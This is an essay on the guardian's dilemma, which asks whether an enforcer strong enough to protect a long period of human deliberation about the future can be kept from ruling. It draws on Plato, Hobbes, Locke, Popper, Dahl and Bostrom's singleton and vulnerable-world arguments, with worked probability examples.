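# The Guardian's Dilemma: Can an Enforcer Strong Enough to Protect Deliberation Be Kept from Ruling?

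## Why protecting deliberation seems to need a powerful enforcer

The guardian's dilemma is that a power strong enough to protect people from everyone else is also strong enough to rule them. Political thinkers have offered answers since Plato, most of them about the danger that ordinary states pose to their subjects' lives and goods. In the past decade the problem has come up again in work on humanity's long-term future. Several philosophers in this field want people to deliberate, perhaps for a very long time, before anyone does something that later generations cannot undo. Such deliberation needs protection from those unwilling to wait, which seems to require an enforcer, meaning any person, body, state, coalition or machine system that can stop others by force.

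### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill introduced the proposal in 2018 and called it the long reflection. Humanity would first cut the risk of its own extinction to almost nothing, then work out what is of value before settling space or committing itself to one kind of civilisation. *Quotes about the long reflection* (Aird, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and, on another occasion, suggested a million years. He argues that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today probably hold views just as bad without noticing, and that a civilisation that may last billions of years has time for the delay. The philosopher Toby Ord took up the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He guessed that the reflection would last centuries or more, with ordinary life and most kinds of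 progress continuing, somewhat as in the Renaissance.

In this debate, an irreversible move is an action that later generations could not undo, or could undo only at prohibitive sacrifice. Lock-in is when one set of values or one ruling power persists for an extremely long time. Ord's guiding principle for the long reflection is to minimise lock-in, but he recognised that protecting humanity's options requires locking in at least a commitment to avoid catastrophe. He would make that commitment very hard to overturn, as constitutions are, but not permanent.

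The difficulty goes beyond a constitutional clause, though, because the measures that keep options open may permanently entrench a ruler or a set of values. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* records a related complaint that reaching safety already requires large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and cognitive enhancement, which the reflection was supposed to inform.

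MacAskill later described the long reflection as one form that a wider idea, "viatopia", could take. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he defines it as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He is responding to the race among large companies to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, and MacAskill looks for the equivalent for whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society steer: open options, people able and willing to reflect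 on their values, debate in which better arguments win over time, decision procedures that help people realise what they value, and enough stability that these structures "cannot be easily overturned".

This last condition seems to require an enforcer, because a structure that is hard to overturn has to withstand whoever most wants to overturn it. MacAskill does not name an enforcer or specify what else would protect the structure.

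How long an enforcer would have to protect deliberation is now in dispute. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that thinkers in the field take seriously a reflection of only weeks or months, because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, to speed up moral inquiry too. Torges thinks this confuses learning facts with changing what one values. He argues that AI can speed up learning but cannot do much to speed up a change in values, because hearing what one would value after long thought does not make one value it. That change requires engagement, experience and practice, on the timescale of a human life. If he is right, an enforcer would have to protect deliberation for decades at least.

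### How one defector could end it

Suppose that humanity has been deliberating for some years and has not decided whether to settle other stars. One group, impatient or sure of its values, launches a self-replicating probe, which travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material there and sends them on. Say the probe travels at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and the rest of humanity needs ten years to notice, agree and send an interceptor at 99 per cent. The interceptor catches up 110 years after the first launch, about 99 light years out. The nearest star is little more than four light years away, so the probe could have reached it and begun copying itself before the interceptor left. The group would then have decided part of the question while everyone else was still debating it.

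Punishing the group afterwards does not undo the launch. The threat of punishment can deter only those who care what happens to them, and deterring nearly everybody is not enough here. Suppose a thousand groups are able to launch such a probe, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any given century. The chance that none of them launches is about 37 per cent over the first century and about one in 22,000 over ten centuries. Over a single month it is 99.9 per cent, so the dispute over how long deliberation should last matters a great deal to whether it needs a powerful enforcer.

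A reader told Aird in 2020 that people could take such actions unilaterally, and that only a totalitarian world government seemed able to stop them. Aird replied that the long reflection would forbid only actions that might prove to be major, irreversible mistakes, and would leave the rest of life alone. He added that a humanity safe enough to begin the reflection would probably have found good answers to this problem by then. The first reply limits what an enforcer may forbid, but the enforcer would need just as much power, because the few prohibited actions are the ones that determined and capable groups would attempt. The second reply is fair, but humanity might have made itself safe by already setting up a dominant power. The economist Robin Hanson, who called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea" in *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), also expected it to require far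 more intrusive global coordination than exists today.

### Madison and Weingast

James Madison gave the classic statement of the dilemma for ordinary government in February 1788, in *The Federalist 51*, which defended the proposed United States Constitution to the voters of New York. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control the government. Because men govern men, the framers must first enable the government to control the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself". Madison considered dependence on the people the main control on government, but thought experience had shown the need for others.

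A less famous passage in the same essay bears more directly on a guardian of deliberation. Madison wrote that a society can protect a minority from the majority by creating a will independent of society itself, as hereditary monarchies do. He thought this protection precarious, because an independent power may take up the majority's unjust views as readily as the minority's rightful interests, and may turn against both groups. An enforcer that stands above a worldwide debate in order to be impartial would be an independent power of this kind.

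Two centuries later, in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), the political scientist Barry Weingast stated the dilemma in economic terms: markets need a state that protects property and enforces contracts, but a state strong enough to do that is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. An enforcer has to be able to compel people, because one whose decisions they can ignore protects nobody. According to a Hoover Institution text on property rights, the same power lets a government revoke those rights for its own benefit.

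Weingast's remedy was political institutions, above all federalism, that credibly commit the state to honouring rights. The obstacle is a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop him. A king who wants to borrow money has every reason to promise repayment, but much less reason to repay once he has spent it. Lenders can foresee this, so the king's ability to default leads them to lend less or nothing, even if he never defaults.

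### What changes when deliberation takes the place of wealth

A police force that fails to prevent some burglaries is still worth having, because most people keep most of their goods. But a single successful probe launch may settle the question under deliberation for good. The guardian of a deliberation therefore needs a more complete reach than any government Madison or Weingast had in mind.

Abuse is also harder to see. A merchant whose goods the crown seizes knows what he has lost and what it was worth, and a later government can compensate him. An enforcer can distort a deliberation by deciding who may speak, which research is too dangerous to publish and when debate must end. If the participants then come to share the enforcer's opinions, nobody may be left who thinks anything went wrong. The enforcer also can't keep out of the argument entirely. Police guarding property need to know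 who owns what, but an enforcer guarding the long reflection needs a view on which actions are irreversible and grave enough to prevent, which is one of the questions people will be deliberating about.

Even an enforcer with no ambition to rule could damage the deliberation it protects. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that war, trade and growth have disciplined human thought by punishing people who get the world wrong, and that without them ideas will spread because they are pleasant to believe or useful for shaming opponents. He adds that Japan produced no great advance that he knows of during its centuries of seclusion. His evidence is a handful of analogies, and he admits to attacking a harsh, anti-growth reading of the proposal that its proponents may not intend. Ord, for one, expects progress to continue. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online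 essay, supports a weaker claim that is harder to dismiss. It is hopeful because humans have somehow made progress on such questions over a very long time, for reasons that remain mysterious, and it recommends preserving the environment in which they did so. Nobody can tell an enforcer which of its restrictions are harmless without knowing which features of that environment matter.

### The argument in five premises

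None of these writers sets out the whole argument from protected deliberation to the danger of rule. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. Deliberation is safe only if something can stop every actor capable of an irreversible move.
2. Whatever can stop every actor must be stronger than each of them and than any likely coalition of them.
3. An enforcer can turn that strength to other ends.
4. Nothing is left that could stop the enforcer.
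5. Some enforcers will want to rule, that is, to impose their own will at the expense of the people they protect.

The probe example supports premise 1, and MacAskill's own proposals support premise 2. In a passage from his book *What We Owe the Future* that Larks quotes, MacAskill wants to prevent any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer all the others, possibly through international laws that cap a country's population. Whatever enforces such a law against the most powerful country has to be stronger than that country. It would have, or come close to having, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. The term covers a democratic world government as well as a tyranny, so it doesn't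 specify how the enforcer behaves.

Premise 3 is plausible for armies and police forces but less plausible for narrow instruments. A system that could only shoot down departing spacecraft would be a poor tool for governing a city, although its owner could still sell permission to leave.

Premise 4 does not quite follow from premise 2, because an enforcer could outmatch every coalition likely to form for the purpose of defecting and still be weaker than everyone else combined. Whether everyone else would unite against an enforcer that had begun to abuse its position is a separate question, and several of the answers depend on it. The enforcer's scale strengthens the premise. As Larks notes, subjects of past empires could sometimes flee to the hills, which limited how badly their rulers could treat them. If an enforcer covered the whole world, people would have nowhere to flee and no foreign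 power to call on.

Premises 1 to 4 establish only that the enforcer would be able to rule. Premise 5 adds that some enforcers would do so, so the argument shows a risk, not a certainty. The risk accumulates over a long reflection because the post changes hands and one bad holder may be enough. An expiry date on the enforcer's power helps less than it might seem to. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can entrench themselves for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. Ten such terms would total 10,230 years, about the length he once proposed for the reflection itself. He calls this effect lock-in escape velocity, and he also hopes to use it for good, through a one-month pause in AI development that decision-makers extend as they see the need.

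An enforcer's ability to rule does harm even if the enforcer never uses it. Weingast's lenders are reluctant to lend because the king could default, and people may likewise hold back in argument if they know an enforcer could overrule them.

Nearly every answer to the dilemma denies one of its premises. Plato denies premise 5 by having the city select and educate its guardians so that they have no wish to exploit it. The economist Mancur Olson also denies premise 5, but on grounds of self-interest. His stationary bandit, a ruler who taxes the same subjects year after year, gains from their prosperity and so has reason to spare it. Those who would keep an armed enforcer obedient deny premise 3, since soldiers may refuse to turn their strength on the government, and rulers can make it harder for the armed forces to overthrow them, which is called coup-proofing. Others deny premise 4, either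 by dividing power between branches and governments so that each part of the enforcer can check the rest, or by giving every party a veto so that any one of them can halt the enforcer.

Those who propose a self-enforcing limit deny premise 4, because they think subjects who act together can still stop a ruler. Such a limit holds without an outside enforcer because the people it binds do better by keeping it. To act together, the subjects need common knowledge of where the limit lies, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Those who would do without a guardian deny premise 1 or premise 2. They think that deliberation can survive some defectors or that actors can restrain one another without a superior. Thomas Hobbes accepts the conclusion that a sovereign who protects everyone will be able to rule everyone, but he argues that people should still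 submit to him because life without him is worse.

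## Trustworthy guardians: Plato and his critics

Plato attacked the fifth premise, that some enforcers will want to rule. If only people with no wish to exploit the post ever hold it, their strength threatens nobody. Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930) is a dialogue of about 375 BC in which Socrates and his friends design an ideal city. It describes a detailed method for finding such people and keeping them that way.

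### The method of the *Republic*

The difficulty appears as soon as the city needs soldiers. A guardian has to be quick, strong and high-spirited, and Socrates asks how people of that temperament will avoid being savage to one another and to the other citizens. He briefly concludes that a good guardian is impossible, since the job requires both gentleness and ferocity. Then he recalls that well-bred watchdogs are gentle with those they know and fierce with strangers. The combination therefore occurs in nature, and the founders can look for children who have it.

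Education then has to preserve the balance. The children study music, which for Plato includes poetry, and they train their bodies. Too much athletics would make them brutal, and too much music soft. For future rulers, Book 7 adds ten years of mathematical study from the age of twenty, five years of philosophical argument and fifteen in military commands and junior offices, so nobody governs before fifty.

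The city tests their loyalty throughout. Plato reasons that people look after what they love, and love whatever they think prospers when they prosper. The examiners therefore look for those who have always believed that the city's good is their own, and then test that belief. Plato says people can be robbed of a conviction by argument or forgetfulness, forced out of it by pain, or bewitched out of it by pleasure or fear. So the young face tasks designed to mislead them, then hardships, then frights and temptations, much as trainers lead colts towards noise to see whether they shy. Only those who pass these tests as boys, youths and men become rulers, and the younger soldiers serve as their armed helpers.

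A "noble lie" reinforces the guardians' loyalty. The city tells everyone, including the rulers if they will believe it, that the earth bore all citizens as siblings and that God mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the helpers, and iron and brass into farmers and craftsmen. The story also requires rulers to demote their own children if they find brass in them, and to promote a farmer's child who shows gold.

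The final measure limits what guardians could gain by turning on the citizens. Socrates says it would be monstrous for shepherds to rear dogs that attack the sheep out of hunger or indiscipline. The guardians therefore own nothing beyond necessities. They live in a camp, eat at a common table, keep no storeroom closed to others, and receive just enough food to last the year. They may not touch gold or silver. Book 5 also abolishes their families, so no parent knows their own child and no guardian has a household to enrich. Plato warns that guardians who acquired land and money would become their fellow citizens' "enemies and masters".

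Plato's treatment of the guardians is much more careful than a famous remark in Book 3 of the *Republic* suggests. Socrates says there that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk and lose track of where he is, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took the exchange as a sign of Plato's optimism about rulers. But the exchange is about drunkenness, and a few pages later Socrates puts the guardians under lifelong observation and takes away their property. When Glaucon says that their education has surely been good enough, Socrates declines to affirm it.

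The strongest case for trustworthy guardians therefore rests on incentives as well as trust. An enforcer who has no property or known heirs and has spent decades under observation has far less to gain from abusing power than the borrowing kings whose promises Weingast's lenders doubted. Plato still expected the arrangement to fail eventually. In Book 8 the rulers miscalculate the proper season for breeding, unfit children reach office, and the guardians divide up the land and enslave the people they used to protect.

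The ban on property also does little to restrain a guardian who wants nothing for himself but is certain that he knows how others should live. That certainty may be more dangerous than greed in someone who is supposed to protect a deliberation.

### Plato's doubts in the *Laws*

In old age Plato wrote a second, longer plan for a city, the *Laws* (R. G. Bury's translation, 1926). In it, an unnamed Athenian advising the founders of a colony in Crete tells them a story about the age of the god Cronos. Cronos knew that no human being can have unaccountable control of all human affairs without becoming full of pride and injustice. He therefore set a race of spirits nobler than humans over the cities, just as humans, not oxen, rule oxen. Since no such rulers are now available, the Athenian recommends the nearest substitute, obedience to law as the work of reason.

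Book 9 gives the argument without the myth. The Athenian says it is hard to see that politics should serve the public interest and that individuals gain when it does. If a man who does see this becomes an autocrat who answers to nobody, his mortal nature will still push him towards pleasure and self-interest until he fills himself and the whole state with evils. Plato allows one exception. A person born with the right nature by divine grace would need no laws over him, because no law is mightier than knowledge. But such a nature "exists nowhere at all, except in small degree", so people must settle for law, which is second best because it cannot foresee every case.

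This passage directly challenges the *Republic*'s method. The examiners observe candidates before they hold supreme power, but the corruption the Athenian describes begins once they have it. No test could reproduce that temptation exactly without giving candidates the power.

Scholars disagree about how far Plato had changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026), one common explanation is that he lost faith in virtuous autocrats after failing to reform the government of Syracuse, in Sicily. The entry finds this explanation weak because Plato thought the Syracusan ruler was badly brought up and a poor philosopher, so his failure shows little about well-trained rulers. It does read Book 9 as applying even to rulers with full knowledge. Yet in Book 4 of the *Laws*, the Athenian still says that the best constitution begins only when the greatest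 power meets wisdom and temperance in one person. He seems willing to rely on an exceptional ruler to found a state, but not to leave any ruler unchecked afterwards.

In the *Laws*, Plato adds accountability to good character. Magistrates become "servants to the law", and the highest office goes to the citizen who has obeyed the laws best. Auditors examine officials, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes the difficulty of finding auditors better than the people they audit. Plato has all the citizens nominate and elect the auditors. Any citizen may then accuse an auditor of corruption before a court of other auditors, senior officials and selected judges.

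### Juvenal's warders

The question "Who will guard the guards?", which most people now attach to Plato's guardians, comes from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a Roman satire on women written around AD 100, some five centuries after Plato. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife, and Juvenal asks who will guard the guards, because she will begin her affairs with them. In a longer version, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899, she rewards the guards with sex, and they keep quiet because they share in the offence. Editors still argue over which lines are genuine.

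Plato feared that the guard dogs would turn on the sheep, whereas in Juvenal's original joke the guards sell their services to the person they are supposed to restrain. An enforcer guarding a long reflection could fail in either way, by making itself master of everyone or by taking a bribe to keep quiet about a group that wants to launch a probe. A guardian who owns nothing is harder to bribe with money, but could still accept other kinds of bribes, as Juvenal's guards do.

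### Popper and Dahl

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known modern attack on Plato's approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In chapter 7 of the first volume, he argues that Plato misled political philosophy by asking who should rule. Few people would dispute answers such as "the wisest" or "the best", but these answers help very little. Good rulers are rare and hard to identify, so Popper thinks a sensible theory should plan for bad ones. He would ask instead how to organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

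Popper also rejects the assumption behind the old question, that power is essentially unchecked and that only the choice of its holder matters. Even a tyrant depends on police and henchmen. For Popper, the important distinction is whether people can remove a government without bloodshed, for instance by an election, or only by revolution. Plato's guardians, however good they are, can be removed only by revolution.

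In the same chapter, Popper also argues that intellectual excellence depends on independence and a readiness to criticise, but that people in authority tend to promote those who agree with them and obey. If so, a body of guardians that chooses its own successors will gradually lose the people most likely to notice that it has gone wrong.

Popper's remedy works better for ordinary government than for the guardian of a deliberation. A bad enforcer might lock in its values before anyone could vote it out. The power to remove the enforcer can also be dangerous, because a majority that tires of waiting and wants to settle the stars at once could use it to end the reflection.

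The political scientist Robert Dahl gave Plato's side a fuller hearing in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), partly through an imagined conversation between a democrat and an advocate of guardianship, his term for rule by a specially qualified minority. Such rulers would need to know which ends are good, want those ends, and know how to reach them. Dahl doubts that they would meet any of these requirements. He argues that no science of the good exists that could identify some people as moral experts. Technical experts know narrow fields, but large decisions depend on trade-offs and on how much risk is acceptable. In nuclear strategy, for example, engineering knowledge can't settle which cities it would be right to endanger. Dahl also doubts that rulers would keep their good intentions once they held unchecked power, and he argues that people shut out of government have no way to defend their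 own interests.

Defenders of guardianship often compare rulers to doctors, whose patients don't vote on the treatment. Dahl replies that patients keep the right to refuse a doctor's advice or find another doctor, so delegating a task to experts is different from giving up the final say. He concludes that democracy at its worst is a misfortune, but guardianship at its worst is far worse, as examples from the twentieth century show.

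His doubt about moral expertise is especially damaging here. Plato's rulers are fit to govern because they have finished their education and know what is good, but in a long reflection nobody knows that yet. The city's noble lie would be another obstacle, because guardians whose loyalty depends on a story that nobody may question are poorly suited to protecting open inquiry.

### What can be said for the guardians

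A defender can answer that the enforcer has a narrower job than Plato's guardians. It could protect a debate about the good without having settled what the good is, just as a referee does not have to know which side deserves to win. This reply has some force, though the enforcer would still need some moral judgement to decide which actions to forbid. The job requires restraint above all, and Plato's tests of composure might detect restraint better than they detect wisdom.

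The stronger reply is that the critics rely on character too. An election removes a ruler only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner. Popper accepts this, comparing institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design. Hurwicz observes that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers whose ethics rule out corruption. Armies cultivate a professional ethos for the same reason, and AI developers could train their systems to refuse unlawful orders. Rules can reduce how much virtue a government needs, but somebody still has to apply them, even when they would gain by breaking them.

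History offers only rough tests of Plato's recipe, and the Ottoman janissaries are one of the closer ones. The sultans took boys from Christian families, trained them for years and at first barred them from marriage and trade. The corps was formidable and for a long time largely loyal. The restrictions later lapsed, and in 1622 janissaries deposed and killed Sultan Osman II, who was thought to be planning to replace them. A defender of Plato could say that the method worked while the sultans kept to it, but the janissaries had good reason to want the restrictions lifted and the weapons to press for it.

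### Choosing the choosers

How well selection works depends a good deal on who applies. Suppose one person in ten would abuse unchecked power, and the tests pass 95 per cent of honest candidates but only 5 per cent of would-be abusers. If the candidates are a fair sample of the population, about one successful candidate in 170 is an abuser. If would-be abusers are ten times as likely to apply as everyone else, the figure rises to about one in 18, and the chance of at least one abuser among ten successive holders of the post is 43 per cent. Real tests may be less accurate than this, because an ambitious candidate who knows he is being examined can behave well until he has the post.

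Plato saw the problem of ambition and wanted rulers who would rather not rule. In the *Republic*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers could have a better life than ruling, so the city must compel them to take office. Reluctance is a sensible thing to look for in a ruler, but once it becomes a qualification, ambitious people will learn to fake it. The city would also need someone strong enough to compel the philosophers, and that person would be the real enforcer.

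Drawing lots deals with ambition more directly, because a lottery among all citizens gives the ambitious no advantage. The *Laws* combines lottery with election. For the city's council, citizens elect 180 people from each of four property classes, and a lottery then picks half of them. Plato's stated aim was a balance between monarchy and democracy. The lottery also makes it harder for an organised group to fill the council with its own members, though it gives up some of the benefit of careful selection.

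None of these devices removes the need to trust the selectors. In the *Republic* the rulers train and choose their successors, so one bad generation can produce another. The *Laws* spreads the choice among many citizens and lets its auditors judge one another, which works as long as most of them are honest at the same time. Even then, someone has to make the first selection, and the Athenian admits that the first colonists will be strangers to one another and will lack the education that is supposed to make them good judges of character. The founding philosophers in the *Republic* take a harsher approach, sending everyone over ten out of the city and raising the children themselves. But founders able to do that would already hold the power that the guardians' long training is meant to make safe.

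## One undivided sovereign: Hobbes and Locke

In *Leviathan* (1651), published at the end of the English civil wars, Thomas Hobbes recommended submission even to a sovereign who might turn out badly. He did not count on finding virtuous founders or training virtuous rulers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he reasoned that almost any government is better than civil war, and that every government short of an absolute one tends to collapse into it.

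### Life without a common power

Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, starts from a rough physical equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. People quarrel over gain, safety and reputation. Safety matters most to the argument, because it gives even peaceable people a reason to attack. A man who cannot tell whether his neighbour means to strike does best to strike first, and his neighbour can reason the same way.

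Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people are known to be willing to fight, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not one shower. Nobody farms, builds or studies then, because nobody can expect to keep the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He asks readers who find this too gloomy why they lock their doors at night and lock their chests against their own servants, even though laws and armed officers already protect them.

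Promises to behave better do not help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes also rejects two alternatives to a sovereign. A small alliance offers little security, since a few extra men on the other side can defeat it. A commander appointed for a single war is no better, because once the common enemy has gone, the allies' interests diverge and they fight one another. The same objection applies to any enforcer meant to serve only until a danger passes, unless the danger does pass. Hobbes's solution is for each person to agree with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, and to treat whatever that sovereign does as his own act.

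### Why nobody may judge the sovereign

The sovereign promises nothing in this agreement. If the sovereign did, Hobbes argues in chapter 18 (*Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*), and some subjects accused him of breaking his word while others denied it, there would be no judge to settle the matter and they would be back to fighting. Appointing a judge would not solve this, because anyone with the power to punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, and so on without end (chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*). In chapter 20 (*Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*), Hobbes warns that whoever wants to reduce the sovereign's power must submit to a greater power that can limit it.

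Hobbes thought dividing the power was no safer. Courts need soldiers to carry out their judgments, and soldiers need taxes to pay them, so a ruler who gives away one of these powers makes the others useless. If separate bodies hold them, each can paralyse the rest, and each has some of the means to fight when they disagree. He blamed the English Civil War on the widespread belief that King, Lords and Commons shared sovereignty in a "mixed monarchy", which he regarded as three factions.

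The regress argument proves less than Hobbes wanted. Any dispute that ends must end with somebody's decision, but different bodies can have the last word on different questions, and a body can have the last word without commanding the army. The United States has divided these powers since 1789 and has fought one civil war, far fewer than his theory would predict. Hobbes could reply that the war followed an attempt at secession, and that the Constitution did not say who should judge whether a state could leave.

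Hobbes's sovereign would be an awkward guardian for a long reflection. Because people act on their opinions, Hobbes gives the sovereign the right, in chapter 18, to judge which doctrines threaten peace, who may address crowds and who examines books before publication. He grants that only truth should matter in judging doctrine, but adds that no doctrine contrary to peace can be true.

Hobbes had several reasons for calling a sovereign's abuses the lesser evil. He thought the worst that any form of government does to the people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. He also argued that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because rulers draw their strength from their subjects' vigour, an idea that Olson later developed. And he thought people exaggerate the burden of every small tax but fail to foresee the disasters it prevents. When people asked where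 subjects had ever acknowledged such a power, he asked them which kingdom had long been free of civil war.

The comparison is much less one-sided after the twentieth century. By most estimates, the Khmer Rouge government killed around a fifth of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, several times as many people as had died in the civil war that brought it to power.

### Locke's polecats and lions

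John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains the classic reply to Hobbes, though Locke was writing mainly against Sir Robert Filmer, a defender of the divine right of kings. Locke argues that people leave the state of nature because everyone there is judge in his own case, and they want a common authority to appeal to. An absolute prince can settle quarrels among his subjects, but they have no one to appeal to in a quarrel with him, so they are still in the state of nature with him. They are also worse off than before, because they have lost the liberty to judge and defend their own rights, and they face a man "corrupted with flattery, and armed with power".

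Locke writes in section 93 that people who accept this bargain would have to be so foolish as to guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He also denies that absolute power improves anybody. A man who would have been violent in the woods would probably not be much better on a throne, where learned men would justify what he did. Locke allows that early peoples may have trusted one excellent man with power and come to no harm, but his successors were "of another stamp".

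Section 137 makes the same point with numbers. A person exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than one exposed to the arbitrary will of 100,000 separate men. Nobody can be sure that the commander's will is better than anyone else's, and his force is 100,000 times as great.

Locke's solution is a government bound by standing laws and limited to the purpose for which people set it up. He gives the example of a general, who can order a soldier to almost certain death and hang him for deserting, but can't take a farthing of the soldier's money, because taking it has nothing to do with the army's purpose. An enforcer with complete authority over irreversible moves and none over anything else would resemble this general. But a general normally answers to a government that can punish him for robbing his soldiers. Hobbes would ask who could punish the enforcer,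 since it would have nobody above it.

### Hampton on power that rests on obedience

In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), the philosopher Jean Hampton used Hobbes's own premises to argue against his conclusion. The book chapter *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarises that conclusion as the claim that individuals must give up all their rights to a sovereign, who then stands to them as a master to slaves. Hampton argued that Hobbes's people cannot do this, because he describes them as caring above all for their own survival and lets them keep the right to defend their lives. They will therefore go on judging whether obedience keeps them safe, and will stop obeying when they think it doesn't.

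This matters because the sovereign's power consists of other people's obedience. His army is made up of men who follow his orders, and his treasury is filled by the taxes people pay. If enough of them stop obeying, he has no more power than anyone else. On Hampton's account, the subjects have only lent him their power, so he rules for as long as enough of them find it worthwhile. Hobbes comes close to admitting this in chapter 29, where he says a man who lacks protection may seek it anywhere.

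If Hampton is right, the fourth premise of the guardian's dilemma, that nothing is left to stop the enforcer, does not hold for Hobbes's sovereign. But her objection also undermines the security Hobbes promised, because subjects who can judge the sovereign can disagree about him and fight. The objection also applies only to an enforcer that needs many people's obedience, and an enforcer may not need it once AGI exists.

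### From kingdoms to the world

Hobbes's argument seems to apply to kings as much as to private people, since kings have no common power over them either. He noticed this in chapter 13, where he compares sovereigns to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Yet he did not call for a world sovereign. He says that kings keep their subjects in work by preparing for war, so hostility between kings does not cause the misery that hostility between individuals does.

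Immanuel Kant took the prospect of a world state more seriously and feared it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred a world of separate states, even though their rivalry may lead to war, to their merger under one power that has outgrown the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. A universal monarchy would therefore become a soulless despotism of the kind Locke warned against, destroy the seeds of good in its subjects and finally collapse into the anarchy Hobbes feared.

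Technology has since weakened Hobbes's reason for leaving kings alone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people oppose, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

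Hobbes held that people are equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would restore that equality and extend it, since the weakest could then destroy whole cities. Bostrom also imagines a weapon that makes it safe to strike first, which would give governments the same motive to attack that Hobbes saw in frightened neighbours.

Such weapons also weaken Locke's comparison. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would choose to destroy civilisation, and that each of Locke's 100,000 separate men could do it alone. The chance that at least one of them would choose to is 63 per cent. If only their commander could do it, and he were as likely as any other man to choose to, the chance would be one in 100,000. Locke's comparison therefore holds only while a man acting alone can do limited damage. But the commander may well be worse than the average man, since ambitious people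 seek such posts and power corrupts those who hold them.

A singleton would end the semi-anarchic condition. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as something that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be much less conspicuous than Hobbes's monarch. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and is almost undetectable in daily life. The great attraction of a singleton is that it could stop arms races and a destructive race to colonise space.

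Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that the considerations he raises need to be weighed with others before they support definite policies. He warns that intense surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He thinks a bad singleton might be "perpetually stable" because it would have no rival states to correct it. A good one could guard against decline by deliberately preserving a variety of societies.

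*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay responding to Bostrom, raises the simpler doubt that a state that could prevent a catastrophe by watching everyone might not use its surveillance for that purpose. In the worst case, it might itself cause a disaster in order to stay in power.

### Weighing the two risks

Hobbes and Locke disagree about which danger is greater, and the answer depends on the yearly risk of each. To use invented figures, suppose that without an enforcer there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that someone makes an irreversible move, half the rate in the earlier example of the thousand groups with probes. The chance of getting through 200 years safely is then 0.995 to the power of 200, or 37 per cent. Now suppose that an enforcer cuts this risk to 0.05 per cent a year but adds a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of abusing its power permanently. The chance of escaping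 both for 200 years is 61 per cent, so these figures favour Hobbes.

The result changes quickly with the risk of abuse:

| Yearly risk of permanent abuse | Chance of safety after 200 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 61% |
| 0.45% | 37% (the same as with no enforcer) |
| 1% | 12% |

An enforcer is worth having if the yearly risk of abuse is smaller than the yearly risk it removes, which here is 0.45 percentage points. The original enforcer, with its 0.2 per cent risk of abuse, would do more harm than good if the risk without an enforcer were below about 0.25 per cent a year.

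Nobody knows the real figures. An essay on world government for the Cato Institute gives the example of a democratic world state with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. At that rate, the chance of dictatorship within a century is 63 per cent, not the 37 per cent given in the essay, which is the chance of avoiding it. If such dictatorships were permanent, the last row of the table would apply, and it strongly favours Locke's position.

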